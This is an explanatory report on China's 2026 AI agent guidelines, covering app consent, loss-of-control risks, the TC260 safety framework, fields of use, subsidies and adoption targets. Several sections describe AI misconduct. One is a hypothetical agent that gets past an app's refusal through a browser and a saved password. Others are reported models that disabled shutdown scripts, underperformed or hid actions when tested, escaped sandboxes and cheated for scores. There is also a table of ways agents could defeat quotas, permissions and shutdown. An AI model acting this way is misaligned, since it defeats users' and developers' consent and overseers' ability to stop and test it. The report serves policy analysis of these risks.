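Suppose a woman asks the agent on her phone to order beef noodles that cost at most 40 yuan and arrive before seven. She always uses the same delivery app, and the app's developer has refused consent.

1. The agent works out what she wants, where she lives and how much it may spend.
2. It checks the app's declaration and finds the refusal. It may not search the menu or place the order there, although she is logged in and has given a clear instruction.
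3. It looks for another delivery app that has agreed. It should ask her before using one, because the other company would receive her address and might charge more.
4. If she says no, or there is no other app, the agent tells her that it cannot place the order. It can presumably still open her usual app and leave the rest to her.

The decision categories in item 6 divide authority between the user and the agent. The notice also gives authority to the app's developer, and the user cannot overrule the developer's refusal, even on her own phone and with her own account.

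An agent designed to finish its task might try to get around an app's refusal by opening the delivery company's website in a browser that has given consent and logging in with a saved password. This would clearly defeat the purpose of the rule, though a manufacturer might argue that it was allowed because the notice, as reported, concerns apps. It would also resemble the "unauthorized autonomous action" on the China Academy of Industrial Internet's list of ten risks, which the academy warns can lead to dangerous operations such as deleting data. The safest design is for the agent to stop trying to use a service when its app refuses access, and to report the refusal.

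Consent from the delivery app may not be enough either, because a different company often handles the payment.

| Delivery app | Payment app | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Agrees | Order and pay within the user's authorization |
| Agrees | Refuses or has not replied | Fill the basket and leave the payment to the user |
| Refuses or has not replied | Either | Nothing in that app; suggest another or hand over to the user |

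The arrangement in the second row might be best for many people, because the agent does the tedious part and the user sees the final price before any payment.

A delivery company might welcome an agent that searches the menu but not one that collects hundreds of new-customer coupons. The reports on the notice describe only a declaration of whether the developer agrees. If the form offers no further choice, cautious companies will probably refuse all agents.

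### Who gains from the consent rule

Phone makers want as many apps as possible to give their agents access. People are keeping their phones for longer, and Chinese shipments fell 4.2 percent in the first half of 2026, to about 134 million, according to figures from the research firm IDC in Yicai Global. An agent that carries out tasks would give people a reason to buy a new phone. ZTE has a particular interest after years of losing market share, and Caixin Global reports that the company regards AI phones as a "disruptive innovation". But an agent that cannot use WeChat or the main shopping apps is much harder to sell. The Korean newspaper Electronic Times reported in July that the industry expected system permissions, services and users' trust to matter more to competition than the quality of the AI model.

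Early sales suggest some demand for such phones. The M153 sold out quickly and resale prices kept climbing, according to City News Service's *Doubao AI Phone Becomes Unexpected Hit in China* (2025). But this was a small batch of a preview model, and some buyers may have wanted a novelty or a quick profit. An agent that takes spoken instructions could be very useful to people who cannot see a screen well, and they lose the most when a popular app blocks it.

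Agents threaten large apps' revenue as well as their security. Someone ordering noodles by hand scrolls past advertisements and may add a drink, while an agent skips the advertisements and orders only the noodles. If the agent also compares three delivery services each time, the app loses its hold on the customer and becomes one supplier among several. TMTPost's *What If ByteDance’s Doubao AI Smartphone Belonged to Tencent?* therefore describes the clash as a fight over who controls the gateway to AI services, though it accepts that the assistant crossed many developers' security limits. A December 2025 forum in Beijing, quoted by Lawfare (2026), likewise identified both the control of traffic and the boundaries of data security as issues.

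Small developers could gain or lose. A little-known delivery app that signs early might receive orders that a bigger rival has turned down. But it first has to learn about the declaration and complete it, because failing to complete it counts against the app. The agent's maker would also have to choose it over other apps that have agreed, and might charge for that.

The case for consent is strongest for banking, payments and private messages. A bank has to investigate when money disappears and may have to bear the loss, so it has good reason to decide which software can operate its app. WeChat messages belong partly to the people who wrote them, and a user's friends have not agreed to let his agent read theirs. Combined with the identity code, consent could also make agents safer to admit, because the bank could recognize an approved agent instead of guessing whether a series of taps came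 from a thief.

These reasons are much weaker when an agent is only looking up the price of noodles. A company that blocks this in its app may be protecting its advertising revenue, and it does not have to give a reason. The user could read the same menu aloud to a friend to compare prices. Critics can fairly say that the rule gives the owners of the biggest apps a veto over competing assistants, and that these owners can easily justify a refusal by citing security.

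Damai, which sells concert tickets, could have a good reason to keep agents away from the checkout but hardly any to stop them from looking up the date of a concert. Touts have long used software to buy tickets faster than people can. If Damai admitted every phone's agent, the tickets might go to whoever had the quickest one.

The rule looks least fair when an app's owner also has a competing agent. Tencent has its own agent inside WeChat, which may not need the kind of access that Doubao does. Tencent could then refuse Doubao on security grounds while its own agent read and answered the same messages. Tencent's agent might be safer, because Tencent controls both sides of the connection, but an outsider could not check this from a signed refusal.

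MIIT could reduce this problem and keep most of the security benefit by letting developers allow searches but refuse payments, and by requiring a reason when a very large app refuses. It could also make a company that admits its own agent offer the same terms to others that pass the same tests. This last condition would be the hardest to enforce, since Tencent would know far more about WeChat's security than the officials judging its reasons. The payment association's August pact bans exclusive deals only for payments by agents, so it would not help someone whose assistant cannot read a menu.

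## Loss of control and other severe risks

MIIT's rules for phones assume that an agent stops when an app refuses it access. The guidelines also briefly address the possibility that an agent does not stop. In Geopolitechs' translation, item 8 lists "loss of operational control" among the risks that security research should address, and the basic principles call for preventing "systemic risks". The practical measures are mostly in items 2 and 10.

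AI safety researchers usually use "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer correct or switch off an AI system. The guidelines do not define the phrase or describe such a scenario. In the guidelines, the phrase seems to cover any agent that its operator cannot steer, including a purchasing agent that orders stock all night because of a software fault.

### Stopping an agent that misbehaves

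Item 2 concerns the tools developers use to build and run agents. It calls for tools to detect abnormal behaviour and tools to detect adversarial samples, which are inputs altered to mislead a model. These should make it easier to discover, intervene in, block and recover from an agent's "non-compliant" behaviour.

Suppose a pharmacy chain's agent reorders medicines, and one night it orders ten times the usual amount of a sedative from a supplier it has never used. A monitoring program flags the order (discovery) and sends it to the night manager for review (intervention). If the agent keeps placing such orders, the program withdraws its access to the ordering system (blocking). The chain then cancels the orders and corrects its stock records (recovery).

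The same program might miss an agent that spread the purchase over forty nights, or one that behaved differently while somebody was checking.

The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, says that the guidelines require developers to improve these abilities. Item 2 does not require this or specify who should develop or use the tools.

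### Early warning and criminal use

Item 10 deals with two separate problems, one of which is harm that spreads. For this, the guidelines propose permanent mechanisms to identify risks, give early warning and intervene. People and machines would together review, intercept and block agents' actions. In practice, software would probably stop the clear cases and pass the doubtful ones to a person.

The aim is to prevent "systemic security risks". Zhao Zhiguo, a former chief engineer of MIIT, told an internet security conference in the summer of 2026 that as agents move into manufacturing, finance and energy, a single flaw could quickly set off a chain reaction across networks and industries, Xinhua reported. For example, if every large pharmacy chain used the same agent and all of them received a false report of a shortage, each might double its order, and together they could cause a real shortage.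 No single chain would see anything alarming, so early warning would depend on somebody with data from many companies. Item 10 does not name anyone for this role.

People can also use agents for automated attacks, privacy violations, false information or fraud, and the agent may then be doing exactly what its user wants. Zhao Jingwu, the Beihang University law scholar, sees attackers as having an advantage because agents can scan for software flaws, try passwords and write phishing emails nonstop, while defenders still rely on people. The engineer Wu Hequan concludes that security systems need the same ability to perceive, predict and adapt. This fits item 10's joint review by people and machines, but it would also put more agents with extensive permissions inside the systems that most need protection.

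### What the guidelines leave out

Some foreign rules on advanced AI add duties once a model passes a threshold of ability or computing power. The 38 items set no such threshold and lack several related measures.

| Missing measure | Closest passage in the guidelines | The gap |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Item 11 grades agents by setting and potential impact | No level of ability triggers extra duties |
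| Tests for dangerous abilities | Item 8 covers security tests; item 12 covers function, performance, quality and compliance | No test of whether an agent can deceive its evaluators, copy itself or carry out a cyberattack |
| Duties on developers' internal use | The principles cover research and development; item 9 proposes security standards from development onwards | No specific duty for agents that a developer runs only in-house |
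| A guaranteed off switch | Items 2 and 10 call for better ways to block agents | No requirement that a person can shut an agent down |

Because the tiers in item 11 have no capability threshold, an office assistant would belong in the lighter tier even if its underlying model could hack into a bank. Item 1 promotes better task planning, long-term memory and cooperation among agents, which make agents more useful but harder to supervise. It includes no safety tests for these abilities.

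The gap on internal use matters because developers usually run a new agent before anyone else does, and the binding measures on generative AI exempt internal use.

Chinese institutions do test for some of these dangers outside the guidelines. In February 2026, MIIT's research institute CAICT added a "frontier safety" category to its AI safety benchmark, according to *AI Safety in China #26*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organization Concordia AI. The category covers deception, loss of control, self-awareness and misuse in dangerous fields. The three bodies could have referred to such tests in item 8 or 12 but did not.

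### The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0

On 14 September 2026, four months after the guidelines, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published a fuller official account of severe risks in the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260 prepared the text with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance, according to the announcement on the CAC's social media account (网信中国, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026).

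The framework is not binding. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a scholar of AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, calls it a benchmark that regulators may follow when overseeing AI products. A company would not face a fine for ignoring it, but might find it harder to show after an accident that it had been careful.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) divides risks into three classes, and severe risks appear in all of them.

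| Class | Source of the risk | Examples of severe risks |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Flaws in models, algorithms, data and computing systems | A model acquires permissions or outside resources without approval, hides its abilities or refuses instructions |
| Application | Failures and misuse when people put AI to work | An agent with a legitimate task attacks a computer system to complete it |
| Derivative | Effects on society, the environment and ethics | AI escapes human control |

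The application class has a section on agents, which covers misuse of identities and permissions, faulty planning, compromised tools and corrupted memory. Most of these risks also appeared in the warnings about OpenClaw. Faulty planning, unlike the others, needs no attacker, because an agent may misunderstand the request or drift away from it as conditions change. The framework also has an appendix on managing the risks of agents.

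A box on unexpected autonomous behaviour draws on industry reports. Some models kept working after being ordered to stop, and changed or disabled the script meant to shut them down. Others recognized that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. Some models also broke out of an isolated environment to improve their test scores and entered real systems outside it.

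TC260 concludes that such behaviour threatens people's ability to interrupt an AI system and the validity of safety tests. The threat to safety tests is a problem for the guidelines, because items 8, 11 and 12 rely on testing. If an agent can tell when it is being tested, a good result is weak evidence of how it will behave in a hospital or a bank.

Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, which helped to draft the framework, said that safety guardrails still lacked regular professional testing. In CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a combination of company self-assessment, outside verification and spot checks by regulators. That would be stricter than the self-assessment planned for everyday products under item 11.

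### How it differs from version 2.0

The first version of China's AI security governance framework, from September 2024, included the risk that future AI might obtain resources by itself, copy itself, develop self-awareness and compete with humans for control, which the Straits Times reports could not be ruled out. Version 2.0, published on 15 September 2025, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". It also introduced graded levels of risk, according to CADE's *China releases version 2.0 of AI security governance framework*. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw version 2.0 as a sign of growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

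Version 3.0 keeps the principle and cites agents' loss of behavioural control as a prominent risk. According to Wen, its clearest change is the separate treatment of agents and of embodied AI, such as robots. He links this to the shift from models that answer questions to agents whose actions affect the physical world.

The first version treated loss of control as a scenario about future AI, whereas the third describes behaviour that companies and testers have already reported. Its preface says that AI shows a "self-accelerating" trend, in which models learn and improve themselves, and that people should watch whether this outruns their ability to predict and control it. TC260 also wants research into shared norms for catastrophic risks, a subject the guidelines do not mention.

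The framework grades risk by setting, as item 11 does, and also by the system's level of intelligence and the scale of use. The office assistant that could break into a bank might therefore receive closer attention because of its abilities, even though its job is harmless.

### The case that ordinary limits are enough

Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts think accounts of catastrophic risks from agents are sometimes overstated. They say these accounts assume an agent with unlimited resources and permissions, when people can cap its computing and credit, restrict its access and shut it down. Geopolitechs does not name the experts, so it is hard to judge how common this view is or whether they have tested it.

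Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a CAICT report that gave loss of control "medium-low priority". CAICT rated the possible harm as very high but the near-term likelihood and technological maturity as low, and it recommended long-term monitoring. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) finds that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable.

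Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, doubts for a different reason that the danger is close. He wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the risks that American companies were debating, and suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up before they could feel them. His argument offers little reassurance if Chinese developers do catch up.

Politics also affects the debate. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Beijing has dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and sees calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. An official who took catastrophic risk seriously in public would strengthen the case for a slowdown. This gives people a political reason to favour the technical argument about limits, though it doesn't make that argument wrong.

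### The case that agents can get around limits

Zheng Nanning, who briefed China's Politburo on AI in April 2025, is among the most prominent Chinese scientists to warn about losing control of AI. At the World AI Conference that July, he said that AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves could escape control, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. Chinese and foreign scientists who met alongside the conference signed the "Shanghai Consensus", which calls for red lines and for research into AI that is safe by design.

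People in industry have similar worries about systems already in use. Li reports that Xiao Yajun, a deputy head of cybersecurity and privacy at Huawei, told the October 2026 computer conference that agents could form unprecedented "super-complex systems" and that the biggest challenge was keeping them within set boundaries. Zhao Zhiguo said the danger had widened from technical faults to loss of control over decisions, with unpredictable consequences. A paper from the AI company DeepSeek, co-written by the company's founder, warns that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy".

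Li Zhongrui, a researcher at the security company DARKNAVY, explains why limits may fail without any attacker. In some recent cases, he told The Paper, a Shanghai news site, nobody had ordered an attack, and the model cheated to finish its task or get a higher score. He adds that agents that learn from one another and act together can magnify a local fault. Hu Yanping of the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics says that an agent may try every available method to reach its goal, including prohibited ones.

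Wei Tao of Ant Group takes a position between the two sides. He does not worry about how bad an agent might be, because he sees it as clever but naive and very easy to mislead. On this view, the limits need to protect agents from manipulation as much as they protect people from agents.

Outside China, researchers at Anthropic have warned that increasingly powerful models could escape human control and even cause human extinction. The columnist Thorbecke resists such apocalyptic language but still expects Chinese agents to show worrying behaviour soon, because Chinese companies have invested heavily in them.

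### Whether the limits hold

Both sides agree that limits matter but disagree about whether those limits will constrain an agent that can look for gaps in them.

| Limit | Why it should work | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Computing quota | An agent cannot run without processors | It uses another account or an outside service that the quota does not cover |
| Credit ceiling | The payment company refuses to go above it | Many agents each stay below the ceiling, or the harm costs nothing |
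| Access permissions | The system rejects requests without the right credential | The agent finds a stronger credential or a configuration error |
| Shutdown | The operator can stop the program | The agent can alter the shutdown script, or other agents carry on its work |

In cases reported in 2025 and 2026, agents sometimes exceeded their limits. One Chinese model, for example, exploited a gap in a test sandbox. But The Paper cautions that some of these cases were not escapes and happened because testers had left internet access open by mistake.

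Sceptics can reply that configuring the limits properly would fix each individual case. But companies often make configuration errors, and a capable agent can search for them much faster than a person can. The thousands of OpenClaw copies left open to the internet suggest that many ordinary users don't set such limits carefully either. Still, an agent that can break out of a sandbox is far from being able to keep itself running while its developer, cloud companies and the police try to shut it down. The evidence therefore supports doubts about whether limits will hold much more strongly than it supports predictions of catastrophe.

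As the case of the deleted emails showed, a limit works best when the agent cannot reach it. The same is true of an off switch, which the agent should not have permission to change. Items 6 to 8 support research into permissions and guardrails but do not require controls to be outside the agent's reach.

Many of the reported cases occurred in developers' own tests, before release. A regulator who first sees an agent when a company files it for release would learn about such behaviour only if the company disclosed it. The United States and China have agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, which Thorbecke criticizes because it works only after something has gone wrong. It also depends on developers telling their own governments about incidents, and the guidelines do not specifically require a company to report that an agent escaped its control.

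## The 19 fields of use and the means of promotion

Despite these risks, the three bodies want people and organizations to use agents widely. Items 15 to 33 of the guidelines describe 19 fields of use. Items 1 and 34 to 38 cover the technology, test sites and customers that developers need. The last column of the table shows where Geopolitechs' translation uses "explore" or "gradually", words that commit officials to less than "develop" or "promote".

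| Group | Item and field | What agents would do, for example | Cautious wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific research | 15 Research | Design experiments, run them and analyse the results | None |
| | 16 R&D assistance | Write and test software, improve engineering designs | None |
| Industrial development | 17 Manufacturing | Schedule production, adjust machines, find defects | None |
| | 18 Energy and resources | Dispatch electricity, find minerals, warn of pollution | None |
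| | 19 Transport | Detect violations, direct emergency crews | None |
| | 20 Farming | Diagnose pests, work with machinery and greenhouses | None |
| | 21 Finance | Predict loan defaults, intercept card fraud | None |
| Consumption | 22 Devices and apps | Shop, navigate and pay bills across apps | None |
| | 23 Culture and tourism | Create music and films, guide tourists | None |
| | 24 Commercial services | Answer customers, clean, move stock | "Explore" for robots in home care |
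| Public welfare | 25 Education | Grade homework, tutor students | "Explore" for teachers' tools |
| | 26 Healthcare | Analyse scans, suggest treatments | "Explore" for administration, "gradually" for advice to patients |
| | 27 Employment | Train workers, help to recover unpaid wages | "Explore" for training and job promotion |
| | 28 Information services | Edit, recommend and moderate content | "Explore" for content governance |
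| Social governance | 29 Government services | Assist with approvals, answer questions | "Explore" for approvals and unrequested offers |
| | 30 Courts | Organize files, review evidence, draft documents | "Explore" for all of these |
| | 31 Public safety | Warn of disasters, dispatch rescuers | "Explore" for both |
| | 32 Cities | Support planning, construction and building management | "Explore" |
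| | 33 Tendering | Run and supervise bidding | "Explore" |

Every item on welfare and governance contains "explore", a word that no item on research or industry uses as a caution. Risk alone doesn't explain the difference, because the guidelines also use "develop" for agents that dispatch electricity, which could black out a city, and for agents that help with credit approval, which could turn away good borrowers. The drafters may have been more careful where citizens deal directly with the state or with public services.

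### Manufacturing

Under item 17, agents would schedule production, tune machines and inspect products, working with robots and automated lines. Factories are a good place to start because staff can measure most results immediately.

One phone factory uses an agent to help fit battery covers, which must sit within 0.05 millimetres of the frame. Engineers used to spend four hours adjusting the camera system that guides this step. The agent now recommends settings in two minutes, the factory's head, Tang Jiaxiong, told CCTV in September 2026. Agents are already in 40 percent of the equipment at the factory's 260 workstations. The agent saves time on each adjustment rather than on each phone, so the value of the saving depends on how often the line needs new settings.

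MIIT, the central cyberspace office and other bodies issued a separate plan for AI in manufacturing in January 2026. The plan, available in English from CSET as *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, stresses agents for many industries. Its two appendices describe in unusual detail how to use large models in fields such as aerospace, drugs and semiconductors.

Official counts of industrial agents are hard to compare. Beijing's plan for 2026 to 2028 aims for 100 "high-level" agents (Lu, 2026, *北京推动人工智能赋能工业互联网高质量发展*), but by July 2026 one city-backed platform already had more than 1,200. Many of those are presumably small tools that would not meet the plan's standard.

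### Healthcare

Item 26 calls for better agents to analyse scans, reason about diagnoses and draw up treatment plans. It would only "explore" agents that manage drugs, operating schedules and records, and "gradually develop" agents that question patients before an appointment or explain test results to them.

This order looks odd because a wrong treatment plan is usually more dangerous than a wrong schedule. One explanation is that hospitals already have diagnostic software to improve. A doctor can also reject a bad suggestion, while a patient who reads an agent's explanation at home may have nobody to check it.

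In the first half of 2026, Beijing Tiantan Hospital introduced an agent that drafts reports on head CT scans. The hospital produces 400 to 500 of these reports a day, and a doctor needs 15 to 20 minutes to read each scan. CCTV reported that the agent drafts a report in under a minute, with an overall accuracy of nearly 90 percent. Liu Ya'ou, the head of radiology, said doctors check the drafts and correct whatever the agent missed or described badly.

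If "accuracy" means the share of drafts without mistakes, doctors have to correct at least 40 reports a day. Because they don't know in advance which ones, they have to look at every scan again, and they save less time than the drop from 20 minutes to one suggests. The report includes no figures for the time spent on rechecking or for mistakes that doctors overlooked.

### Government approvals and courts

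Item 29 would "explore" agents that assist with administrative approvals. If a café owner applied for a food licence without a floor plan, an agent could point this out within seconds. The item would also "explore" offering people services before they ask, which the guidelines call "services finding people". A city's agent could tell new parents which benefits they can claim, but only if it had access to their family records.

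The word "assisted" suggests that an official still makes the decision, but officials with hundreds of applications to process may stop checking, just as users may stop checking approval prompts.

Courts would "explore" agents that help throughout a case, from entering information to reviewing evidence and generating legal documents. Reviewing evidence is close to judging, unlike the clerical work of entering information. If an agent's summary omits a contradiction between two witnesses, the judge may never look for it.

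Shanghai is paying for agents that government staff can share. A city tender sets a maximum price of 65.98 million yuan, budgets 40.65 million for the first year, and runs until the end of 2027. The contractor will build agents and knowledge bases for frequent government tasks on the city's existing model platform. These figures are spending limits and don't measure whether approvals become faster or fairer. No court seems to have published comparable figures. CAICT and Peking University's *政务智能体发展研究报告* (2025) describes government agents as moving from proof of concept towards large-scale use.

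### Online content

Item 28 would "explore" using agents to govern online content. It also encourages publishers and platforms to develop agents for editing, translation, recommendations, moderation, "emotional counseling" and "public opinion guidance". The guidelines list "public opinion guidance" under public welfare, though it is a standard term in Chinese propaganda work for steering what people read and think about public affairs.

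The guidelines don't describe what such an agent would do. After a chemical leak, it might detect residents' anger, show them official safety advice and draft replies to their questions. It could also push a truthful complaint so far down the page that nobody read it. Readers can't object to the suppression of a post they never saw, whereas a café owner knows when her licence application has failed.

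The labelling measures would also apply to comments that an agent wrote in support of a policy. Labels would make the comments less convincing as a sign of public support, so whoever ran the agent would have a reason to leave the labels off.

Neither the platforms nor the authorities appear to have published figures on opinion-guidance agents. The numbers from Beijing's campaign against abuses of AI apps cover deleted content and closed accounts but don't show how much of that work agents did. The most useful figure would be the number of lawful posts that agents wrongly removed.

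### Technology, test sites and customers

Item 1 calls for better general-purpose models, industry-specific models and more high-quality data. Beijing has begun work on 140 industry datasets and formed ten groups of companies in software, medicine, cybersecurity and telecoms, according to *算力部署、软件智能技改、“模型首方案” ……北京最高补贴3000万* from Beijing Fabu, the city government's news service.

Item 34 calls for China's open-source communities to concentrate on agents and make them compatible with open-source chips, operating systems and models. Beijing is combining RISC-V, a chip design standard that anyone may use, with an open-source operating system for agents called Lingji OS. According to Geopolitechs, the wider aim is to keep China's AI infrastructure from depending on foreign technology. But an open design doesn't supply the factories that make advanced chips, and Beijing's officials still list a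 shortage of high-performance computing among their problems.

Under item 35, industry alliances and shared laboratories would work on common technologies, standards and training. The item also encourages app companies and device makers to cooperate, but the dispute over the Doubao phone shows that this is difficult.

To help developers find customers, item 36 proposes stores for agents, platforms that match developers with buyers, and competitions in which a buyer sets a problem for companies to solve. A hospital could use such a competition, for example, to get an agent that plans the use of its operating theatres, instead of choosing from finished products.

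Item 37 promotes pilot projects and the opening of "key application scenarios", in which organizations let developers try their products in real work. Beijing's plan for opening scenarios aims for at least 100 city-level demonstrations by 2028, along with 15 of national importance. Haidian, a university district in Beijing, is offering city management and public services as test sites.

Developers gain data they couldn't collect in a laboratory. Lin Jianhua, a deputy director of Beijing's development and reform commission, expects agents to improve with use, because each interaction produces feedback. However, residents who call a city hotline may not know they are helping to test a product, and item 37 doesn't mention asking their permission.

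### Selling abroad and the Manus decision

Item 38 encourages companies to show their agents at international events and adapt them to foreign laws and cultures, and promises guidance on compliance. Eleven days before the guidelines came out, the NDRC showed that this support for foreign expansion has limits.

On 27 April 2026, China's office for foreign investment security reviews prohibited the American company Meta from buying Manus and ordered the parties to unwind the deal. Meta had announced the purchase in December 2025, at a valuation of more than $2 billion. Manus's Chinese founders had moved its headquarters to Singapore, cut its staff in China and turned to overseas customers.

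*China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026) reports that the NDRC announced the decision in a single sentence, which cited "laws and regulations" but no specific concern. The reasons can therefore only be inferred. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, points to the transfer of technology developed largely in China, the company's data and engineers, and the apparent attempt to avoid Chinese regulation by moving to Singapore. Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, believes this was the first publicly reported ban on a foreign purchase in China's AI sector under review rules that took effect in 2021.

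Those rules cover foreign investors who gain control of a business in a sensitive field, including "key technologies". An investor with less than half of the shares can still have control if it can influence the company's decisions, staff or technology. Zhou concludes that regulators consider where a business really comes from, so a foreign address offers little protection.

The decision is compatible with item 38, which covers product sales. A Chinese company may sell its agent to a hotel in Bangkok but may be unable to sell itself to an American competitor of Alibaba. This keeps technology and engineers under Chinese control, but it also removes some of the richest potential buyers, so early investors may offer founders less money.

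In June, Manus's early investors, including Tencent, were planning to buy the company back for $2 billion, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). Manus was also considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. By September it was operating independently again under its founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

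### Who pays for adoption

The guidelines contain no budget, and local governments provide subsidies under their own conditions. Beijing presented its ten measures on agents on 23 July 2026. Its largest grants, of up to 100 million yuan, are for key projects that the city selects on merit from companies' proposals for research, shared platforms or demonstration projects, according to *北京推出10条举措加快智能体引领发展* (Zhang, 2026). The 30 million yuan mentioned earlier is a separate limit on funding for computing, software upgrades and "first model solutions", apparently the first uses of new model-based products.

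An October 2025 draft programme for Beijing's sub-centre, an administrative district east of the old city, sets out smaller sums but clearer conditions.

| Programme | What it pays for | Maximum | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing's ten measures | Research, shared platforms, demonstrations | 100 million yuan | Selection on merit |
| Beijing's ten measures | Computing, software upgrades, "first model solutions" | 30 million yuan | Eligibility criteria |
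| Sub-centre draft | Rented computing | 30% of the contract, up to 500,000 yuan a year | An unrelated supplier; notable results for the full rate |
| Sub-centre draft | Data for models and agents | 10% of yearly purchases, up to 1 million yuan | An unrelated seller on an approved exchange |
| Sub-centre draft | Filing a generative AI service | 1 million yuan, once | Completed filing and good results in use |

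The sub-centre's limits favour small companies. A company that rents computing for 1 million yuan could get back 300,000 yuan, or 30 percent, while one that spends 5 million would get back 500,000, or 10 percent. The reward for filing pays companies to complete a step that the law may already require.

The city of Beijing also wants to subsidize the use of agents. AI companies usually charge by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. The city encourages its districts to issue vouchers for tokens and agent services, and it encourages banks and insurers to develop products that support the use of agents, according to Yicai's *北京：鼓励发展Token（词元）经济 加大算力券等支持力度* (2026). Haidian district already has a token voucher policy, Xinhua reported.

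Token vouchers reward consumption, which is a weakness because an agent that needs ten attempts to fill in a form uses more tokens than one that succeeds the first time. Beijing's officials seem aware of this, since the measures encourage a shift from charging for quantity to charging for quality, but the measures include no method for assessing quality.

Most of the money for developing AI is probably private. Beijing's AI companies raised more than 95 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, over 30 percent of the national total. The city's largest grant is about a thousandth of what those companies raised. It would matter little to ByteDance but could pay for a small company's first large project.

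### Whether deployed agents work and pay

The figures from the phone factory and Tiantan Hospital are promising, but they come from organizations that chose to show their agents on state television. Beijing officials also say that a research agent can write a review of scientific literature in three hours with 90 percent accuracy, and that it has produced 40,000 of them. This could save a scientist weeks of reading if checking each review for errors doesn't take nearly as long.

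Reports from companies are less encouraging. An agent may review a contract correctly nine times and then miss an obvious error on the tenth, according to *从场景到组织* (Sun, 2026), an article in a Chinese management magazine. An agent's mistakes vary and can change when the developer updates the model, whereas ordinary software tends to fail the same way until somebody fixes it.

Agents also cost money every time they run. Sun writes that many companies still budget for them as one-off projects and then spend more than they planned. They often measure the hours an agent saves without checking whether this raises revenue or cuts costs. Some projects face cancellation because nobody can show their value, even though the technology works.

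Sun cites a 2025 McKinsey survey in which more than 80 percent of companies used AI in at least one part of their business, but only about 6 percent had significant financial returns. The survey covered AI in general and predates many current agents, so it's weak evidence about the agents companies are buying now. Some companies that sell specialized agents have reached $100 million or more in annual revenue within a year, which shows strong demand but doesn't prove that their customers recoup what they spend.

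Poorly organized company records are a common obstacle. Wu Yunsheng of Tencent Cloud told Caixin that demand for business agents had doubled and that the difficulty was connecting them to companies' data and processes. A purchasing agent, for example, can't compare suppliers if half the prices are in old emails. Sun recommends starting with frequent tasks that have clear rules and tolerate some mistakes, such as checking expense claims. People should keep the final say on loans, diagnoses and legal documents.

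Evidence on jobs is much scarcer, and Chinese authorities do not appear to have published figures on how many jobs agents have removed or created. Item 27 promotes agents for training, labour disputes and the recovery of unpaid wages, but doesn't mention workers whom agents replace. Beijing's measures promise training in the use of AI tools.

The city also supports "one-person companies", whose founders use agents for work they might otherwise hire people to do. Dong Peng, who moved into a Haidian business park in June, told CCTV that agents help with paperwork and product development. Dong's product is an agent that helps factories switch quickly between small batches of different goods. The park has nearly 100 agent-related projects. Without agents, some of these businesses might never have started, and others might have hired staff.

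## The target of 70 percent adoption by 2027

The subsidies and pilot projects serve a national target for adoption of new-generation smart terminals, agents and similar applications to exceed 70 percent by 2027. The target comes from the State Council's *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (the AI Plus Opinions), released on 26 August 2025, not from the guidelines. It rises to more than 90 percent by 2030. The goal for 2035 has no percentage and is for China to have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society".

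In Geopolitechs' translation, the guidelines' opening paragraph says that they carry out the Opinions but doesn't mention the 70 percent target. The official from the Cyberspace Administration of China cited the target in the press briefing that day and credited it to the State Council. Four days later, Caixin Global described the guidelines as a step towards 70 percent adoption. That is fair, but someone who read only the news coverage could easily think the guidelines had set the target.

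### Devices and agents in one number

English-language summaries sometimes turn the target into a forecast that 70 percent of major industries will use agents. *'AI+' Initiative to Reshape Economy and Society* (Lin, 2025) comes closer, but still says that AI applications "in six priority areas" will have more than 70 percent adoption. Both versions merge two neighbouring clauses of the Chinese text. The first calls for the deep integration of AI with six fields, and only the second, which doesn't mention the fields, gives the percentage. The six fields are science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and global cooperation, most of which aren't industries.

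The second clause also covers much more than agents. Smart terminals are devices such as AI phones, connected cars and smart-home equipment, and the character 等 ("and similar") leaves the list open. A family that buys a smart speaker might count towards the target without using an agent.

The target could refer to one rate or several. The Opinions' English translation has "penetration rate", while Sinocism's translation of the press briefing has "adoption rates". The Chinese word, 普及率, can be singular or plural. Suppose that out of 100 people, 68 own an AI phone and 20 use an agent, with 15 doing both. Then 73 people do at least one of the two, which would meet a 70 percent target. The average of the two rates, however, would be 44 percent, and if agents had to reach 70 percent separately, they would be 50 points short.

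### No published definition

No ministry appears to have published a method for calculating the rate. Official usage doesn't make clear what it measures, because 普及率 can refer to people or to companies. The China Internet Network Information Center's survey report *第57次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2026) uses the term for the share of the population that has used generative AI. People's Daily used it in October 2026 for the share of larger manufacturers that use AI.

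Chinese officials have defined such targets before. The government's 5G targets come with notes on how to calculate each one. One is 85 percent adoption among individuals, calculated as the number of 5G phone users divided by the national population. A user has to appear in the billing system and take up 5G network resources, so owning a 5G phone isn't enough. Another target is for 45 percent of large and medium-sized industrial firms to use 5G in their production or operations, and the notes specify which official size classes apply. Officials could have set separate rates like these for agents and smart devices.

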